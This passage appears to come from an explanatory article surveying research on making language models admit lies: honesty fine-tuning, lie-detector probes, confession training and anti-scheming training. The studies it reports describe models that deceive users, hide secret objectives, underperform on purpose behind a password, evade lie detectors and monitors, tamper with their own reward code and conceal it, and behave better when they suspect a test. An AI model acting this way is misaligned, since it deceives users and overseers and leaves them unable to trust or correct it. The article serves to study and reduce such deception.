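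### Five lying models and one course of training

In the broadest test, run at Anthropic, Wang and colleagues ruled out "task-specific supervision", meaning labels, examples or anything else that requires understanding the lies they would test on. Developers face the same restriction with lies that nobody has seen.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote about 10,000 system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) for the training data, each leading the model to deceive. In one, the model is a car-repair assistant instructed to play down dangerous faults. In half of the training examples, the user asks whether the assistant has deceptive goals, and it admits to its instructions. In the other half, the assistant has already deceived the user, for example by telling a driver that grinding brakes are normal, and it confesses when asked whether it was honest.

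Two of the five test settings use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. In the other three, researchers trained a Claude model to lie or withhold information. The last column gives the best methods' results.

| Setting | What the model lies about | Why it lies | Honesty after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts it knows or can see in the prompt | Its role gives it a reason to | Near or above 80% |
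| Harm Pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user seems to want to do harm | Near or above 80% |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it is following | Researchers trained it to deny this | Near or above 80% |
| Password Lock | Maths problems that it can solve | Researchers trained it to do worse unless the prompt contains a password | Recovers 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
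| Hidden objective | Its aim of pleasing the models that score its answers | Researchers trained it to conceal this | 36% with fine-tuning, 10% with prompting |

Fine-tuning raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, averaged over the five settings. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. The odds of a dishonest answer fell by a factor of about 3 with fine-tuning alone and about 5 with both. Because the lies were so different, these averages only roughly indicate the effect on any one of them.

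MASK is close to the training data, because both involve system prompts that push the model to mislead someone. The other settings are less similar, since the training data don't include ciphers, passwords or multiple-choice questions about hacking. The hidden objective is a particularly useful test because in the training examples the model only admits to goals written in the prompt, whereas this model had picked up its goal in earlier training and no prompt mentioned it. Fine-tuning still did much better than prompting. It is hard to say how good 36% is, because the model may only partly know its own goal. The model also sometimes confessed without any honesty training. With an honesty prompt, at least one of four answers was honest about as often as a single answer from the most honest version.

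Models trained to lie might stop lying after further training of any kind, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned them on code, ordinary instructions and web text. The honesty data had a clearly greater effect, so the content of the training mattered.

This control also matters for Harm Pressure, where nobody had trained the model to lie. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly when the user seemed to intend harm, so its honesty there started at 0% and could only rise. Each question has two options, so a change that made the model answer at random would have made about half of its answers correct.

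The Password Lock answers may not be lies. Smith and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior rather than its beliefs, and that password-locked models probably engage in very little deception. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that their model knew its answers were wrong. When they quoted its solutions back to it without the password and asked whether the solutions contained false statements, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.87. When the model wrote the user's next message, the message claimed there was an error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but also in 40% of the correct ones. Random noise in the activations unlocked this model very effectively but generally failed elsewhere, which suggests that the wrong answers came from a habit that was easy to disrupt.

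Methods that rely on directions did worse. Wang and colleagues trained truth probes on Claude Haiku 3.5 using statements that followed honest or dishonest instructions, then tested them on role-play lies. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.70 with settings close to those of an earlier study, and 0.82 with the best settings. The earlier study had reported 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also did poorly on lies about the hidden objective, and the researchers stopped pursuing the probes.

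Steering with an honesty vector made the models somewhat more honest, but less so than fine-tuning did. This could mean that fine-tuning changes more than one direction. But the vector came from a single pair of answers, one confessing to harmful goals and one denying them, so it may just have been a poor estimate of the honesty direction. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these failures.

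They also tried to train a separate honest character that would answer only in a special mode, without changing the ordinary assistant. But training the special mode to be honest made the ordinary assistant more honest too, and the special mode still sometimes told the assistant's lies, even when the researchers trained the assistant to lie at the same time. On the learned-character view, this result is hopeful for two characters that differ only in a label, but it is less clear that honesty would spread to a character that appears only in rare situations.

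### Lies that no experimenter planted

Some Chinese developers train their models to give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used these models to test honesty methods. The models occasionally answer truthfully, so they must have the knowledge. The test has 90 questions on 12 such subjects, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention.

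They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the same kinds of examples that Wang and colleagues used. None of the examples covered the censored subjects, so neither model could have learned the censored facts from them. For each question, they collected ten answers and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. The share of facts revealed rose from 26% to 73% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model also improved, but by less.

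Training the model to confess to deceptive instructions also made it more truthful about the treatment of Uyghurs, though the two tasks are very different. This improvement may not mean that honesty spread, because fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies, also made the answers more truthful, although honesty data worked better. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues suggest that further training may simply undo some of the censorship. The replies used in training also mattered. Fine-tuning on the same ordinary questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the model less honest.

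None of their methods eliminated the falsehoods. The researchers also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused. Honesty training therefore had to make truthful answers more common, which is easier than getting a model to give an answer it never gives.

### Learning to admit a false answer

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports a striking transfer result from fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on only 770 examples. The dataset uses each of 385 school-level questions, covering 12 subjects, twice. The assistant answers correctly in one version and falsely in the other. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The model was trained on both the initial answers, including the false ones, and the honest replies.

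They tested the model on four long tasks in which its system prompt gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one, it had to book visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it worked as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. The tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns, and nothing in the training data mentioned hidden objectives. After each task, they asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective.

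The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, giving an F1 score of 0. After the training, the average score was 0.98, and the model falsely confessed in at most 1% of the trials where it had no such objective. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before. In three of the four tasks, the model did equally well when its prompt supplied an innocent cover story to use under questioning.

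Yet the model pursued its hidden objectives as often as before, and a monitoring model still missed them in nearly every case. The trained model had stopped lying about the flights when asked, but it still booked them without telling the user. Training a model to admit its hidden objectives when questioned is useful for audits, but it may not protect a user who has no reason to ask.

The model may also have confessed because training made it less likely to follow the system prompt, which includes an instruction to keep the objective secret. Li, Phuong and Tan found that when a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. They think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

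### Honesty training needs something to correct

Li, Phuong and Tan found that the method depends on teaching the model to give false answers. When they trained only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as text, detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and follow-up questions recovered no details on any task.

The gradient rule may explain this. The original GPT-4.1 already judged supplied answers correctly 99% of the time, so training on admissions alone had almost nothing to correct. Training it only to give false answers lowered that accuracy to 72%. In supervised training on a two-way choice, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong reply, so it would be roughly 28 times as strong at 72% accuracy as at 99%. If this is right, training a model on examples of honesty in situations where it is already honest will do little to reduce its lies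 elsewhere.

For the training to transfer well, the admissions also have to match what the model believes. Li, Phuong and Tan repeated the training with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the transfer disappeared when the model learned to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief. Much of the transfer returned when the model instead learned to call the answer true. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report its beliefs.

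Deliberately teaching falsehoods has a drawback, which Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (2026). They trained some GPT-4.1 models to confess to wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave by itself, and others to confess to its own mistakes. The questions and format were otherwise the same.

| Measure | Answers it never gave | Its own mistakes | No training |
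|---|---|---|---|
| Confesses more often to wrong answers than to right ones, when told to conceal its errors (difference in percentage points) | 48 | 5 | 5 |
| Gets questions wrong that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 48% | 11% | 9% |

Training the model on its own mistakes kept it accurate, but its honesty hardly spread. It was also much worse at revealing hidden objectives than the other version, which almost always admitted to them. The other version's honesty spread further, but it gets nearly half of these questions wrong, which makes it unfit for ordinary use. Li, Phuong and Tan had suggested using a trained copy only to question the original model's work. This was less effective than questioning the trained model about its own work, particularly when the prompt supplied a cover story, but clearly more effective than questioning the original.

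Two possible explanations for the difference don't fit the results. The more obvious one is that a model believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them teaches it nothing about honesty. However, Chaurasia and colleagues found little difference between mistakes that the model made 13% of the time and mistakes that it made 65% of the time. The other is that the model only learned to disown its previous answer, but both versions rejected wrong answers from elsewhere equally often, at 89%. The results come from one model, mostly with a single training run per version.

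In these experiments, honesty spread best when the researchers first created lies for the model to correct. This is a problem for training against rare lies, because a developer whose model seldom lies has few natural examples, and adding artificial ones can make the model less truthful. Reinforcement learning may avoid this problem, since models sometimes cheat on their tasks during training without anyone teaching them to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. However, a model may also report more because it has become more thorough, so better confessions do not necessarily show that it used to lie and stopped.

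### Lie detectors that did not transfer

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that models that have learned to recognise some lies mostly fail to recognise others, even if honesty itself spreads from 385 school questions to secret flight bookings. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. The lies included false statements made in a role, denials of ability, flattery and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. To check what a model believed, they asked it the question neutrally first, then again under pressure.

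They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than without fine-tuning. Training longer or on a wider mix of lies did not close the gap.

We can express this as a share of the effect by converting each AUROC to a gap s between average scores, using AUROC = Φ(s/√2). The gap for trained lie types grew by 1.97. If the model had also started at an AUROC of 0.60 on the other types, the gap there would have grown by 0.38 to 0.60, or 19% to 30% as much. The true share is probably smaller, because plain prompting already did nearly as well as the fine-tuned detectors on those types.

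Detectors transferred better between lies that looked similar. One trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, and both involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies nearly always failed to spot deliberate underperformance. Detectors for one form of flattery worked fairly well on another. Liars' Bench found a similar pattern in probes.

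### Why honest answers may spread further than lie detection

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Training can make a model much more willing to admit a lie without making it any better at recognising one. Suppose a model admits to a hidden objective 1% of the time when it has one and 0.001% of the time when it doesn't. Its F1 score is only 0.02, but its AUROC is 1.0 because it is always more inclined to confess when it has a hidden objective. If training then raises the log-odds of a confession by 7 in both situations, the rates become 92% and 1%, and the F1 score rises to 0.95 while the AUROC stays at 1.0.

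Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Before honesty fine-tuning, the models already recognised their own lies fairly well when asked in a separate conversation, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning together with prompting raised this only to 0.88 but more than doubled the share of honest answers. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen3 model reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting, so fine-tuning could improve it very little.

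The rest of the explanation is conjecture, because nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of training on the same model and the same lies.

A constant push towards honesty may be enough to train a model to answer honestly. Every example of an honest answer pushes the model in that direction, so adding one vector in every context, as some fine-tuning does, would reduce the training loss. This wouldn't work for a detector, because half of its training examples are lies and half are truths, and a constant push towards "yes" helps on one half and hurts equally on the other. The detector has to find features that distinguish the two. Agreement with the user may be enough to detect flattery, and a claim of inability may be enough to detect deliberate underperformance, but neither helps detect other lies.

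This can't be the full explanation, because Li, Phuong and Tan's admissions were also half "yes" and half "no", and the honesty they taught did spread. Another advantage of their data is that each question appeared once with a true answer and once with a false one, which cancels out the topic as matched pairs do. Hopkins and colleagues' lies and truths often came from different prompts. In their chess example, the prompt for the lie includes a threat to shut the model down if it plays too well, while the prompt for the truth only describes the model as a strong player. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the threat rather than the lie.

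Hopkins and colleagues offer three further explanations and tested none of them:

- A model may have no access to the cause of its answer. If a star beside an option led it to choose that option, its later explanation may be an honest guess, and no amount of training can teach it to report a cause that it can't see.
- Some of the supposed lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure may change its answer because of how the user phrased the question, without any attempt to mislead.
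- A role may change what the model believes while it plays that role, in which case the label "lie" is wrong.

The labels were uncertain, and about a quarter of them changed when another model reviewed them with full information. Hopkins and colleagues also limit their conclusion to fine-tuned detectors, and say that other kinds of fine-tuning may transfer and make models more honest about their lies.

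Developers can also use a lie detector to help label training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe on 5% of DolusChat, their collection of about 65,000 prompts that each have one truthful and one deceptive reply. For the remaining prompts, simulated labellers usually preferred the deceptive reply, but nearly always chose the truthful one if the probe flagged the lie. The trained models were honest when the probe caught a large enough share of the lies (ideally more than 90%) or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest reference model. With DPO, which doesn't learn from the model's own attempts, fewer than 25% of replies were deceptive at realistic detection rates. Other conditions produced models that evaded the detector. The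 training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the honesty spreads to other kinds of lie.

### Training against misconduct more broadly

Honesty can also spread as part of a wider set of good traits. In 2026, OpenAI researchers added a small share of data on such traits to ordinary reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer*, the traits included truthfulness, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction, and the training conversations covered fields such as medicine, law and engineering. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, some of which measured deception, sycophancy and cheating on tasks.

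This result mirrors, for good behaviour, the experiments in which bad advice made a model broadly misaligned, and it gives the learned-character view some of the support it lacked. The benchmarks were new to the model, but truthfulness was one of the trained traits, so the deception tests were closer to the training data than readers might assume from the number 53. A count of improved benchmarks also doesn't measure how much any kind of lying decreased.

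An older experiment comes closest to testing for rare misconduct. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, each involving worse behaviour than the last. The early tasks rewarded agreement with the user's politics, and a later one let the model alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model a new kind of task, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

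Denison and colleagues then trained the model to stop cheating on the early tasks, including the flattery. Tampering with the reward became less common but didn't disappear, so training against common misconduct reduced a much rarer kind that the training never included. Before this training, the model tampered in about 0.14% of attempts, or 1,400 in a million, which is still far more common than a one-in-a-million lie. The model had also learned to cheat from the experimenters' own curriculum, and most of its tampering involved no explicit lie.

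The largest measured reduction comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about written principles that forbid covert actions such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. They then measured covert actions in 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, so the odds of a covert action fell by factors of about 37 and 32, respectively.

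That is far more than the factor of 3 to 5 in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. The principles name the general kinds of behaviour that the tests measure, so the tests present new situations more than new kinds of misconduct. A rate of 0.4% is still 4,000 covert actions per million opportunities, and some of the remaining cases were serious.

The trained models also mentioned more often, in their reasoning before acting, that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware of it. Some of the measured reduction may therefore come from models recognising the tests, in which case it would be smaller in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.
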